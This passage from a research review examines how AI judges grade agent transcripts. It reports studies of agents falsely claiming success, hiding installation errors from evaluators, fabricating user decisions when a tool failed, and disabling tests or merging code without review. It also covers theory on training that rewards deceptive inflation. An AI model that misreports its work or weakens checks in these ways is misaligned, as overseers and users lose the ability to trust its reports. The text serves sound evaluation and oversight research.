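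Each judge worked under five conditions. In three, it saw the full transcript, the transcript without the closing message, or only the customer's requests and the tool calls with their results. In the other two, it saw the full transcript and had either a checklist or an instruction to go through the run turn by turn.

| Judge | Full transcript | No closing message | None of the agent's messages | Checklist | Turn by turn |
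|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.494 | 0.458 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.576 | 0.590 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.538 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.517 | 0.535 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.513 |

No combination got above 0.65, and many were no better than guessing. A reworded prompt warning that agents sometimes claim work they have not done did not get above 0.65 either.

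Advani got better results with a much simpler tool, small classifiers trained on the words and word pairs in the closing messages. They scored about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen in training. This result may be partly circular, because messages in the false-success group had to contain completion phrases and messages from successful runs did not have to. But removing the 30 most informative words and phrases hardly changed the result, and a classifier that read everything except the closing message did almost as well as one that read only that message. In both checks, the same tasks could appear in training and testing, so the classifiers may partly have learned which tasks tend to go wrong. The classifiers also transferred poorly between the airline and the retailer, scoring below 0.7 on average when trained on one and tested on the other.

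Advani makes two further comparisons that are less convincing. In one, a team that can review only the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of the false successes with a classifier and 13% with the best judge. These percentages can't come from similar mixtures of runs, because the reported precision implies that false successes made up about 7% of the runs the classifier scored and about 45% of the runs the judge scored. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of the runs.

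In the other comparison, on AppWorld, the best judge reached an AUROC of only 0.54 at separating false successes from honest failures. But the judge had to say whether the agent had completed the task, and the right answer was no for every run. A perfect judge would have given all the runs the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5, so the low figure isn't evidence that the judges failed.

### Does confident wording sway the verdict?

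To explain the poor results on tau2-bench, Advani compared the suspicion scores that three of the judges gave to runs with different closing language. On average, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 scored runs with confident completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs with phrases that admit failure. Advani reports that this held whatever the actual outcome.

The gap alone would not prove much, because runs that admit failure usually are failures, so an accurate judge should find them more suspicious on average. Comparing pairs of failed runs is more informative, because an accurate judge would have no reason to prefer either run. In each of the 25 combinations of judge and condition, the judge found the run that admitted failure more suspicious than the one that falsely claimed success in 70% to 82% of pairs.

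Even this comparison is between different runs, and an agent that gives up may have left other signs of trouble, such as error messages. A smaller test used runs where the agent had failed and said so. GPT-4o rewrote only the closing messages, turning them into confident reports of success, and left the tool calls unchanged. In Advani's example, a message that the agent could not process a refund without manual approval became one saying that the refund had gone through. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 such runs, so the false claim was enough to change about a quarter of the verdicts.

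An agent's reasoning, like its closing message, can sway a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only the reasoning text can make judges pass more failed runs.

### Better verdicts from less evidence

If judges give too much weight to the closing message, removing it should improve their judgments. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five judges, removing it raised the AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640, the highest in the experiment. GPT-4o and o3-mini also improved, Llama 3.3 hardly changed, and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse.

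A real judge can grade better with less evidence if it would otherwise misuse what it sees. An ideal grader would never gain this way, because it could ignore whatever was unhelpful. Without the agent's summary, a judge has to work out the outcome from the tool calls and their results. Designers who trim transcripts should therefore consider what kind of text they are removing, because a tool result is evidence but the agent's summary may be only a claim.

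Some of the agent's other messages seem useful, though. Removing all of the agent's messages, instead of just the last, gave higher figures than the full transcript for three judges and lower figures for two. A judge may need the earlier messages to follow what the agent was trying to do or what the customer had agreed to.

The evidence for this effect is suggestive at best. With about 200 runs, chance can move an AUROC by about 0.08 either way, and the largest improvement was 0.076. Using the same runs in every condition makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than that margin implies, but if the message made no difference, at least four of the five judges would still improve about 19% of the time. The result does fit what Xue and colleagues saw with web agents, whose false closing statements misled even a judge that had every screenshot.

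Removing the message can help only if something better remains. Mohammadi's reply-only judge would have had nothing left to grade but the customer's request.

### Did the judges lack evidence or ignore it?

One objection to using Advani's study here is that the judges were not short of evidence. They had the tool calls and results, and still could not tell false successes from real ones. In an extra condition, three of them also received the official task specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken, which they could have checked against the tool calls. With the specification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.632, and the other two stayed below 0.53.

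The objection is largely right. The experiment shows that judges accept a claim when evidence against it is available, so it does not test what they do when that evidence is missing. It is still relevant, because a judge that accepts a false claim despite contrary tool results is unlikely to become stricter without them. The judges may also sometimes have lacked the detail that contradicted the claim. The classifiers were given tool results cut to 300 characters, and Advani does not say whether the judges' copies were cut too.

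The results may also be outdated, because four of the five judge models are from early 2025 or before. The most recent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the best result in every condition, which suggests that current models would do better, although nobody has repeated the test with them.

Even older models can get past 0.65 on a related task. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, had three small models attempt tasks, some of which the researchers had made impossible, for instance by blocking access to a file. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 then judged whether each final report wrongly implied that the agent had done the task as required. The judges also saw the files involved. These are their AUROC figures:

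| Judge | What it saw of the run | Qwen3-14B as agent | Qwen3-8B as agent | Gemma3-12B as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Final answer | 0.804 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| | Also the last 30% of the transcript | 0.825 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| | Also the full transcript | 0.806 | 0.723 | 0.787 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Final answer | 0.761 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| | Also the last 30% of the transcript | 0.838 | 0.825 | 0.831 |
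| | Also the full transcript | 0.844 | 0.806 | 0.838 |

This test was easier in one respect, because the false reports were mixed with admissions of failure as well as real successes, and a judge can recognise an admission from the final answer alone. That probably explains why the judges did so well without the transcript.

DeepSeek-V3.2 benefited from the transcript, while GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from it and did clearly worse on one agent. For both judges, the last 30% of the transcript was about as useful as the whole. Xu and colleagues suggest that the end of a run usually has the most relevant evidence, and that the rest can distract a judge. In their tasks, the agent's workaround for a blocked file may well have come late in the run. The skipped eligibility check in the kettle case comes in the middle, so a cut in the wrong place would hide it.

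### An audit of undeserved credit

In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked directly for credit that judges give without justification, which an AUROC can't measure. They tested 42 models on up to 233 tasks each. A Qwen model judged 4,096 of the runs, alone or together with automatic checks. The judge saw the task, a rubric, the files the agent had produced and a summary of the run.

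Fixed rules then searched for positive scores with little sign of work behind them, such as runs without a real tool call. They flagged 182. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed these with the complete transcript and decided that 143 of the scores had no support. Liu and colleagues set them to zero. They sorted the mistakes into five patterns:

| Pattern | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|
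| Deadlock loop | The agent repeated the same reasoning or actions until it ran out of room, with the task unfinished | 86 |
| Rubric leakage | The judge mistook the reference answer in its own rubric for the agent's answer | 26 |
| Pseudo-tool-call credulity | The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call but did nothing | 20 |
| Output instability | The agent's output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
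| Timeout with credit | The agent ran out of time and still got points | 4 |

The pseudo-tool calls are the clearest cases of a judge accepting words in place of an action. One task showed the agent a picture of a book and asked it to find which disease the book's author had died from and save the answer to a file. The agent wrote text that looked like a command to save the right answer. It never ran a command, so no file existed, but the judge gave the agent full marks.

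In rubric leakage, the judge's error comes from the rubric rather than the agent's account. In one case, the agent said that a table contained no anomalies, but the judge praised it for finding the two anomalies listed in the rubric. So giving a judge the right answer can cause false passes as well as prevent them.

The 143 cases are 3.5% of the judged runs, so removing them lowered the average score on those runs by at most 3.5 points. But 124 of them came from the 12 models that the researchers ran on their own hardware with a limited context window, and only 19 came from the 30 commercial models. Going by the task counts, the judge gave unsupported credit on about 10% of the runs it judged for the local models and 0.7% for the commercial models. Such errors narrow the apparent gap between weak and strong agents.

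The audit doesn't show whether the judge was too generous overall, because it checked only positive scores. If the judge also failed good work, those mistakes stayed in the results. The audit's rules may also have missed subtler errors, such as a polished report on partly finished work, which strong models are more likely to produce. In a sample of 100 runs that human experts also scored, the audit halved the average difference from the experts' scores, from 0.098 to 0.049.

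### A judge that had to find the evidence

An agent's confident account of its work doesn't always mislead judges. *AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 difficult questions about videos. For each question, people wrote down how they had found the answer, and a model turned their notes into three to seven *milestones*, each naming a piece of evidence that an agent needs. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.7, marked every milestone as covered, partial, incorrect or missing. It also scored the run on up to five aspects, such as whether the agent had gathered the evidence and whether the answer followed from it. The run's overall score is the average of these aspect scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

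The researchers then tried to fool the judge with invented transcripts for 50 questions. These confidently stated the correct answer with plausible general reasoning, but contained no tool calls or observations. Every invented transcript scored below every real transcript from an agent answering the same questions, with averages of 0.096 for the invented ones and 0.758 for the real ones.

In another test, they deleted everything in a real transcript that supported one milestone: the tool calls, the results and every later mention. The score fell by 0.41 on average. In 73% of cases, the judge also downgraded the milestone whose evidence was deleted.

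These judges could also tell runs with right answers from runs with wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody told them the correct answer, but the milestones often came close to stating it. One example asks for the model code on a laptop, and its milestone gives the code, CF-19, so a judge can see at once when an agent has misread the screen.

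These judges were newer than Advani's, and they had to find specific evidence instead of giving one overall verdict. Advani's checklist asked only general questions, such as whether the tool results indicated success. A list of what to look for is evidently not enough on its own, since Advani's judges made little use of the expected actions in the task specification. The different results may come from requiring a separate decision on each item or from using stronger models. No experiment has yet varied these two factors separately on the same runs.

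Another difference is that Advani's judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task, while those in *AgentVidBench* scored how well the transcript supported the answer. All 50 invented transcripts gave the correct answer yet got almost no credit. That is appropriate when the aim is to reward investigation, but a judge that graded outcomes this way would wrongly fail all 50. Likewise, the agent in the deletion test had gathered the missing evidence, so if a length limit had removed those steps, the judge would have marked the agent down even though it had done the work.

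## What do systems learn from graders that see only part of the work?

In theory, training on scores from a partial view can teach an agent to hide its failures, to waste effort on proving its successes, or both. In one experiment, systems made their writing clearly worse when they revised it to satisfy a judge that couldn't see the requirements, but the experiment didn't train them. No published experiment seems to have trained the same agent twice and changed only how much of the work the grader sees.

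### Looking good and being good

The theory comes from Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. It concerns human evaluators, whose comparisons between runs train the agent's reward model. Earlier analyses assumed that these evaluators see everything that happened. Lang and colleagues drop that assumption and keep the others. Their model has these parts:

- **State:** everything that is true in the environment at one moment. A run τ is a sequence of states.
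- **Observation:** what the evaluator sees of the run, here written V(τ) as before.
- **Belief:** B(τ′ | V(τ)), the probability that the evaluator gives to each run τ′ that might lie behind the observation.
- **True return:** G(τ), how good the run really was by the evaluator's own standards.
- **Believed return:** G_obs(τ), the average of G(τ′) over the evaluator's belief. It measures how good the run looks.

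A *policy* is the agent's way of choosing actions. Lang and colleagues show that if each run always produces the same observation, ordinary training with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest average believed return, which may not be the one with the highest average true return.

The evaluator can be wrong about a run in two directions:

overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

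underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

A trained policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the truly best policy and also looks better to the evaluator. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than the best policy's but its true return is also lower, which means that the agent has given up too much return to make its work clear to the evaluator. "Deceptive" here means only that training has favoured behaviour that gives the evaluator false beliefs, and implies nothing about intent.

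By the theorem, a policy that is optimal for believed return but not for true return must show at least one of these faults, provided that the truly best policy isn't also optimal for believed return. For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average of E⁺ minus the average of E⁻. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference grows, which can happen only if overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both.

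### Hidden errors and needless logs

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. In one example, the agent has installed graphics drivers and can then stop or install CUDA, a package that needs them. It can install CUDA normally, so the log shows any error, or add a command that discards error messages. If it discards them and the installation fails, the log is identical to the one produced by stopping after the drivers.

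A successful installation is worth 11, stopping after the drivers 1, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. Suppose the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees a silent log thinks there's a 50% chance it hides a failure. The evaluator then values a silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

| What the agent does after the drivers | True return | Believed return |
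|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training therefore favours hiding the errors, even though the evaluator assumes that half of all silent logs are cover-ups. This holds as long as the evaluator rates a silent log above one with an error message, which, with these payoffs, it does until it assumes that more than 83% of silent logs are cover-ups.

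More suspicion can cause the opposite fault, overjustification. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values stopping at −4.4 and an open attempt at −2.5. Training then favours the attempt, because even a visible failure clears the agent of the suspicion that it is hiding one.

The other example concerns needless logging. The agent has installed Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A normal installation prints nothing if it succeeds. A verbose one prints a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Measured from the point where Python is installed, success is worth 5, failure −1 and doing nothing 0. If the clutter costs 1 and the installation works half the time, the returns are:

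| What the agent does after Python | True return | Believed return if the evaluator gives silence a 10% chance of meaning success | Believed return at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with a verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

An agent learns to produce verbose logs if the evaluator distrusts silent ones, and otherwise learns to do nothing and take the credit. Installing quietly is the best choice, but it never looks best to the evaluator at any level of trust, because doing nothing produces the same silent log without the risk of an error message. The disclosure argument, that a sceptical buyer draws out the truth, assumed that providing proof has no drawbacks. Here the proof is a verbose log, so a sceptical evaluator steers the agent away from the better, quiet installation.

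Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on both examples with a simulated evaluator. The agents switched from one behaviour to another where the theory predicted, except in four settings of the NumPy example. These results confirm the calculations but don't show how often real tasks have payoffs like these.

### If the evaluator is an AI model

The theorem also applies to AI graders, because its proof doesn't require the evaluator to be a person or have beliefs. Any score can replace the believed return, as long as it is on the same scale as the true return. For a judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts, the average overestimation error is the share of runs that are false passes, the average underestimation error is the share that are false fails, and score inflation is overestimation minus underestimation. So if training fully maximises a judge's pass rate but doesn't find the truly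 best policy, the agent will have more false passes than the best policy would, or fewer false fails.

This generality is also a weakness, because the same algebra applies to a grader that sees everything and misjudges it. The theorem describes the kind of fault to expect when a score differs from the truth, but it doesn't predict the size of the difference or show that missing evidence caused it. It also assumes perfect optimisation, and real training stops well short of that.

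Other parts of the model fit AI graders less well:

- **The scale.** Because a reward model's raw scores have no natural zero, one has to calibrate them before the two errors mean anything.
- **What the agent tells the grader.** Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, and explicitly leave out agents that report on their own work. Graders of real agents usually read such reports, and these are the likeliest source of unearned credit. The model therefore probably understates the problem.
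- **A fixed belief.** If the evaluator knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, believed and true return would be equal on average. In the CUDA example, once the agent always hides its errors, a silent log always means a failure. An evaluator who realised this would value silence at −5, and the trick would score 3.0, its true return. A judge with a fixed prompt doesn't adjust in this way. The credit that a clean-looking record deserves can fall during training while the judge goes on giving the same amount.

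A partial view can also do damage when the agent isn't hiding anything. Suppose a shop trains its support agent with a judge that sees only the reply, so the careful and careless kettle refunds get the same score. If the training also includes a small penalty for each extra step, as a designer might add to save money, the careless run scores higher. The agent will tend to drop the eligibility check because it adds a step without raising the judge's score.

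Lang and colleagues tested whether training could correct for the evaluator's blind spots by giving the training algorithm the exact beliefs that the simulated evaluator forms on seeing each log. Ordinary training had picked the wrong behaviour in all four versions of their examples. The corrected training found the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid the errors. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, so no amount of feedback can reveal that the evaluator values the two cases differently.

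This remedy needs a model of what the evaluator believes, which is hard to write down when a person evaluates a complex task. The researchers prove that small errors in that model cause only small errors in the inferred return, but only where the feedback would otherwise be sufficient. Lang has since proposed using a language model's internal representations as a stand-in for the evaluator's beliefs, so nobody has to specify them by hand. With an AI judge, one could at least cheaply measure how it reacts to thousands of test logs, which isn't possible with a person.

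### Two judges with equal accuracy and opposite errors

If training exploits overestimated work, false passes should do more harm than false fails. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* includes a relevant experiment, in which UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a small model that operates phones, was trained on easy tasks from AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks that a program can check. The model attempted each task eight times, and training compared the attempts' scores.

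They did this with four sources of reward: AndroidWorld's own program, which inspects the state of the device, and three models that used the same simple judging prompt with up to 48 screenshots. AndroidWorld's program then measured how many tasks each trained agent could complete.

The study gives each grader's accuracy, precision and recall on 205 AndroidWorld runs that people had labelled. From these one can work out the number of errors of each kind:

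| Source of reward | False passes | False fails | Accuracy | Success on easy tasks after training (best checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1 | 10 | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11 | 5 | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 19 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 18 | 5 | 88.8% | 39.9% |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen each made 23 mistakes, but GPT-5.2's were mostly false fails and Qwen's were mostly false passes. GPT-5.2 passed about 31% of the runs and Qwen about 44%, while the true pass rate was 38%. The agent trained with GPT-5.2, the stricter judge, did slightly better, which fits the idea that false passes are worse than false fails because they directly reward failure.

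The difference is too small to settle anything, and the researchers themselves call the result suggestive. The evaluation covered 61 easy tasks, each attempted three times, so 2.7 points is 5 successes out of 183 attempts. The difference also depends on comparing best checkpoints: the researchers saved the agent every 50 steps and reported the version that scored highest, which tends to favor lucky results. On the full set of 116 tasks, the two agents tied at 25.9% at the end of training.

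The other rows don't support a simple rule about false passes either. GPT-5-mini passed nearly three times as many failures as GPT-5.2 and still trained a better agent, presumably because it also recognised far more of the successes, and an agent learns little from a judge that rejects its good attempts. The program leads by a large margin partly because it also did the final scoring.

The three judges saw the same amount of each run, so the experiment compares kinds of error, not amounts of evidence. Its error counts come from other agents' runs, so they can't show whether the trained agent found new ways to get failures past its judge, which is what the theory of deceptive inflation concerns.

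### Revising to satisfy a judge that can't see the requirements

Systems can also respond to a grader without training, by reading its comments and revising their work. Kumar and colleagues tested this with instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses, which met 84% of the 1,664 requirements. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reported defects, and each model revised its own responses.

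| What the model received before revising | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| A bare request to revise | 87% |
| Complaints from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| An exact list of the unmet requirements | 90% |

The uninformed complaints did harm by leading the models to break requirements they had already met. After these complaints, the models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken after a bare request to revise. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had complained about something that already met the requirement. The other 146 were side effects of edits made for some other reason. The models could still see the instruction and could have ignored the bad advice, but they often followed it.

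Repeated rounds of uninformed complaints made the responses worse. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three. With bare requests to revise, it ended at 90%.

A judge that sees only the response is an extreme case. In a more realistic version, the judge also saw the user's request with the checkable requirements removed, as if they were in a separate system prompt. One round of revision still lowered the share by 8 points, while a bare request to revise raised it by 6. But when the judge saw a random 63% of the requirements, the share rose by 4.2 points, almost as much as the 4.8 points when it saw them all. The effect seems to depend on whether the judge's complaints are correct, and the judge could make mostly useful ones from an incomplete list.

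The comparison with a bare request came out differently on other tasks:

| What the model received | Factual questions: correct before → after | Arithmetic: correct before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from a judge without the key material | 77% → 73% | 88% → 85% |
| A bare request to revise | 77% → 74% | 88% → 69% |
| Complaints from a judge with that material | 77% → 78% | 88% → 86% |

On the factual questions, the judge saw the question and the answer but not the source, as a deployed judge often would. Its complaints did about as much harm as asking for a revision without giving any complaints. On the arithmetic problems, that bare request was by far the most harmful, perhaps because the model has nothing to check a finished solution against and so treats the request as a sign that the answer is wrong. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, uninformed complaints again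 lowered the results on all three tasks, and informed complaints raised them.

The uninformed judge did harm by being too harsh, whereas the usual worry is that graders inflate scores. The system gave up good work to answer mistaken objections. That is closer to overjustification than to deceptive inflation, though the match is loose, because the models weren't choosing whatever would score highest. The experiment also doesn't show what training would do. A revising model acts on each bad complaint immediately, while a training algorithm averages over many attempts, which can cancel random errors but not errors that always favour the same behaviour.

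### Overselling in real coding sessions

If training on partial views teaches agents to look better than they are, the effect should be visible in ordinary use. In 2026, a research team looked for it in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some came from the team's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a growing public collection of sessions by open-source developers.

The team defined *overselling* as communication that would lead a reasonable user to think the work is materially better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports. This is broader than false success, because an agent that finishes the job but says all the tests pass without having run them has oversold its work, even if the tests would have passed. The agent doesn't have to intend to mislead, but an accurate report must have been easy to give. A caveat counts only if it names the specific gap,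 so "let me know if you hit issues" doesn't excuse an unmentioned failure.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about design decisions, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each one, saved the choices in a file as the user's decisions and presented a summary. In a much milder case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login and it had never seen the link.

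Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts with a detailed rubric. It rated a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as when a false report covered untested code that had gone into live use. The team refined the rubric by checking severe verdicts from a random sample of 100 sessions and comparing the judge's verdicts with a small set of human labels. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it.

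The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. In 1.9% of sessions, it found severe cases of the agent weakening a check on its own work, for example by disabling tests or merging code without the required review. Weakening a check can also deprive a later grader of evidence.

The true rate of severe overselling may be higher, because the procedure was designed mainly to avoid false accusations and the judge had to treat doubtful cases as not severe. The team also found it hard to catch misleading omissions, which can require checking an entire session for something that isn't there. The judge also saw only part of the work. The transcripts didn't include the full code, so it sometimes couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered. The 1.8% is a share of all sessions, so it isn't comparable with the false-success rates of 45% or more in simulated customer service, which were shares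 of failed runs.

The measurement doesn't show that partial-view grading causes overselling, because it records what agents do, not how their developers graded them in training. An agent might oversell because it learned from human writing that reports of finished work sound confident, because it lost track of a long session, or because its training graders saw the whole record and misjudged it. The models in the sample worked on different tasks for different users, so even comparing them would provide little evidence about their training.

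Two earlier studies come closer to showing the cause, and Lang and colleagues cite both as evidence for deceptive inflation. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) used a training environment that gave a high reward when the model told users what they wanted to hear and altered a file, unobserved, to make it look true. Training made that behaviour more common. This shows that a model can learn concealment when it is rewarded, but the researchers designed the environment to reward it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that in some settings, training on human feedback made answers more convincing without making them more correct. The evaluators were people short of time, who may have missed evidence they had.

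The phone experiment already has most of what a direct test needs. Someone could train two copies of the same agent with the same judge, showing the judge 48 screenshots for one copy and only the last screenshot for the other, and use the program that inspects the device to count false passes during training. If the theory is right about deceptive inflation, false passes should become more common with the single screenshot, even if the judge is stricter at first when it sees only one.

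## How can a grader be made to look for missing evidence, or withhold credit without it?

Letting a judge query the files, database or application that the agent worked on has the largest measured effect of any remedy so far. Rules about what counts as evidence, and rubrics tuned against known outcomes, have brought smaller gains that could be due to chance. Selecting what the judge sees can remove distractions and save money, but a selection based on the agent's claims will miss whatever the agent left out. All of these remedies change how the judge reaches a score, so a designer can still correct the scores statistically afterwards.

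### A checklist that allows abstention

A simple evidence rule is that a judge may credit a requirement only if the record shows that the agent met it. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, built a grading procedure around this rule:

1. People write general rules for what a good checklist item looks like. They do this once, for all tasks.
2. A model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) applies those rules to one task. It reads the task's instructions and the code of the official tests, but none of the agents' runs, and writes between 4 and 15 items. Each item must quote the instructions, and a program checks that the quotation is real.
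3. A judge (GPT-5.4-mini) reads the log of a run and marks every item YES, NO or ABSTAIN. Tool results and displayed file contents count as evidence, and the agent's own claims do not.
4. The score is the number of YES items divided by the number of YES and NO items. A separate figure, coverage, gives the share of items that the judge could decide.

Suppose the kettle refund had a four-item checklist: the agent confirmed that the order belonged to the customer, read the refund policy, ran the eligibility check before paying, and refunded the right amount. A judge that saw the full transcript would mark the third item NO and the others YES, for a score of 0.75. A judge that saw only the reply would have to abstain on all four items, and the run would get no score.

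Now suppose the transcript has a marked gap just before the payment, where the check might have been. The judge should abstain on the third item, and the score becomes 3 out of 3. Losing the evidence has raised the score from 0.75 to 1.00. Leaving abstentions out of the calculation amounts to assuming that the agent met the undecided requirements as often as the decided ones. Only the drop in coverage to 75% shows that something is missing.

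Qin and colleagues advise against using their score as a training reward without further study, because an agent could learn to fabricate tool output that satisfies an item. Because of how the score treats abstentions, an agent could also raise its score by leaving no evidence about the requirements it failed.

### Nine out of nine, and still a failure

The rule also doesn't help when the deciding fact is outside the log. In a task called sales-pivot-analysis, the log of one run supported all nine checklist items, but the official test program rejected the file the agent saved. Qin and colleagues add the official result as a tenth item, which lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.90. This keeps a failed run from getting a perfect score, but it requires an official test, which already shows whether the run passed without a judge.

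People who read the same kind of log have similar trouble. Annotators rated the progress of 96 runs without knowing the official results. Their ratings averaged 8.9 out of 10 for runs that had passed and 7.9 for runs that had failed.

The checklist's measured advantage is modest. The test used SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks that agents solve with tools, and 4,455 recorded runs. The checklist score separated passing from failing runs with an AUROC of 0.689, against 0.619 when the same model gave each run a single score from 0 to 10. On the runs that both methods scored, the difference was 0.056, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.118. Qin and colleagues conclude that the checklist is more reliable, which is a little too strong because the interval includes zero. The checklist did match people's preference between two runs of the same task in 73% of comparisons, against 61% for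 the single score. Having several questions isn't enough, since a checklist of five general questions, the same for every task, had an AUROC of only 0.613.

The judge mostly followed the evidence rule. In 218 items the judge had marked YES, the researchers replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible wrong value. The judge changed its mark to NO in 73.5% of cases and to ABSTAIN in another 4.6%. It still gave credit in the remaining 22%.

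For some kinds of work, the rule mainly shows how little the log contains. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, the judge abstained on 42% of the items. The researchers paired a successful and a failed attempt at the same bug, and the two attempts tied in 58 of the 74 pairs with usable scores. In one pair, both attempts satisfied all three items drawn from the bug report, and only the official tests revealed that one of the fixes didn't work.

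Qin and colleagues tried denying credit whenever the judge abstained, and the gap between the average scores of passing and failing runs grew from 0.338 to 0.445. But much of that increase is probably a result of how the test was set up. When a run had officially passed, the scoring program had already changed every item covered by an official test to YES, and 82% of the items were of this kind. The remaining abstentions were therefore concentrated in failed runs, so changing them to NO was bound to widen the gap. The researchers kept the original rule on principle, because a lack of evidence isn't evidence of failure.

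### The case against splitting the judgement

Checklists can also make grading less accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared ways of using a rubric on work that experts had already scored. The simplest was to give the model the whole rubric and ask for one score. Two others split the judgement into parts. In one, a model broke the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. In the other, the grader scored each required item separately as 0 or 1, and a program added up the results.

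The table gives the average distance from the experts' score as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better. In each cell, the first figure is for the whole rubric and the second for the split version.

| Work graded | How the rubric was split | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Weighted criteria | 0.134 → 0.136 | 0.119 → 0.155 | 0.128 → 0.142 | 0.129 → 0.167 | 0.136 → 0.180 |
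| Replies to harmful requests | Weighted criteria | 0.098 → 0.235 | 0.105 → 0.196 | 0.114 → 0.218 | 0.146 → 0.251 | 0.133 → 0.387 |
| Agents ordering DNA online | Item by item | 0.038 → 0.086 | 0.045 → 0.076 | 0.041 → 0.086 | 0.105 → 0.131 | 0.060 → 0.081 |
| Answers to biology questions | Item by item | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.152 → 0.136 | 0.175 → 0.148 | 0.263 → 0.155 |

Splitting increased the error in 17 of the 20 comparisons, though many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The exceptions are the three smaller models on the biology answers, where the experts' rubric listed up to 22 points for a single question. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with so many criteria in one prompt.

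The RAND result conflicts less with the SkillsBench result than it seems to. The RAND study measured how closely a grader reproduced an expert's overall score, and a sum of item scores need not match an expert's overall impression. Its item-by-item graders also had to score each item 0 or 1 and could not report missing evidence. The study therefore can't show how checklists work on incomplete records. It also used models that are now old.

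Still, this is a good reason not to adopt a checklist just because it looks rigorous. If the record is complete and only an overall score is needed, putting the whole rubric in one prompt is cheaper to run and probably at least as accurate. A checklist is worth the trouble when someone will act on the individual items, for instance by looking up the evidence for each one marked ABSTAIN, because an overall score doesn't show which items lack evidence.

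### Tuning a rubric on its own mistakes

Instead of writing a better rubric by hand, a designer can let a model revise it in the light of its errors. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, did this with runs whose true outcome a program had already checked:

1. The judge grades a few runs with a general rubric.
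2. The system collects the runs that the judge got wrong.
3. A model reads the rubric, those runs and their true results, and writes a new rubric. It must describe visible signs of success or failure in the transcript.
4. The judge tries the new rubric on a separate set of runs, and the cycle repeats.
5. After about 200 gradings, the designer keeps the rubric that agreed with the true results most often and makes no further changes.

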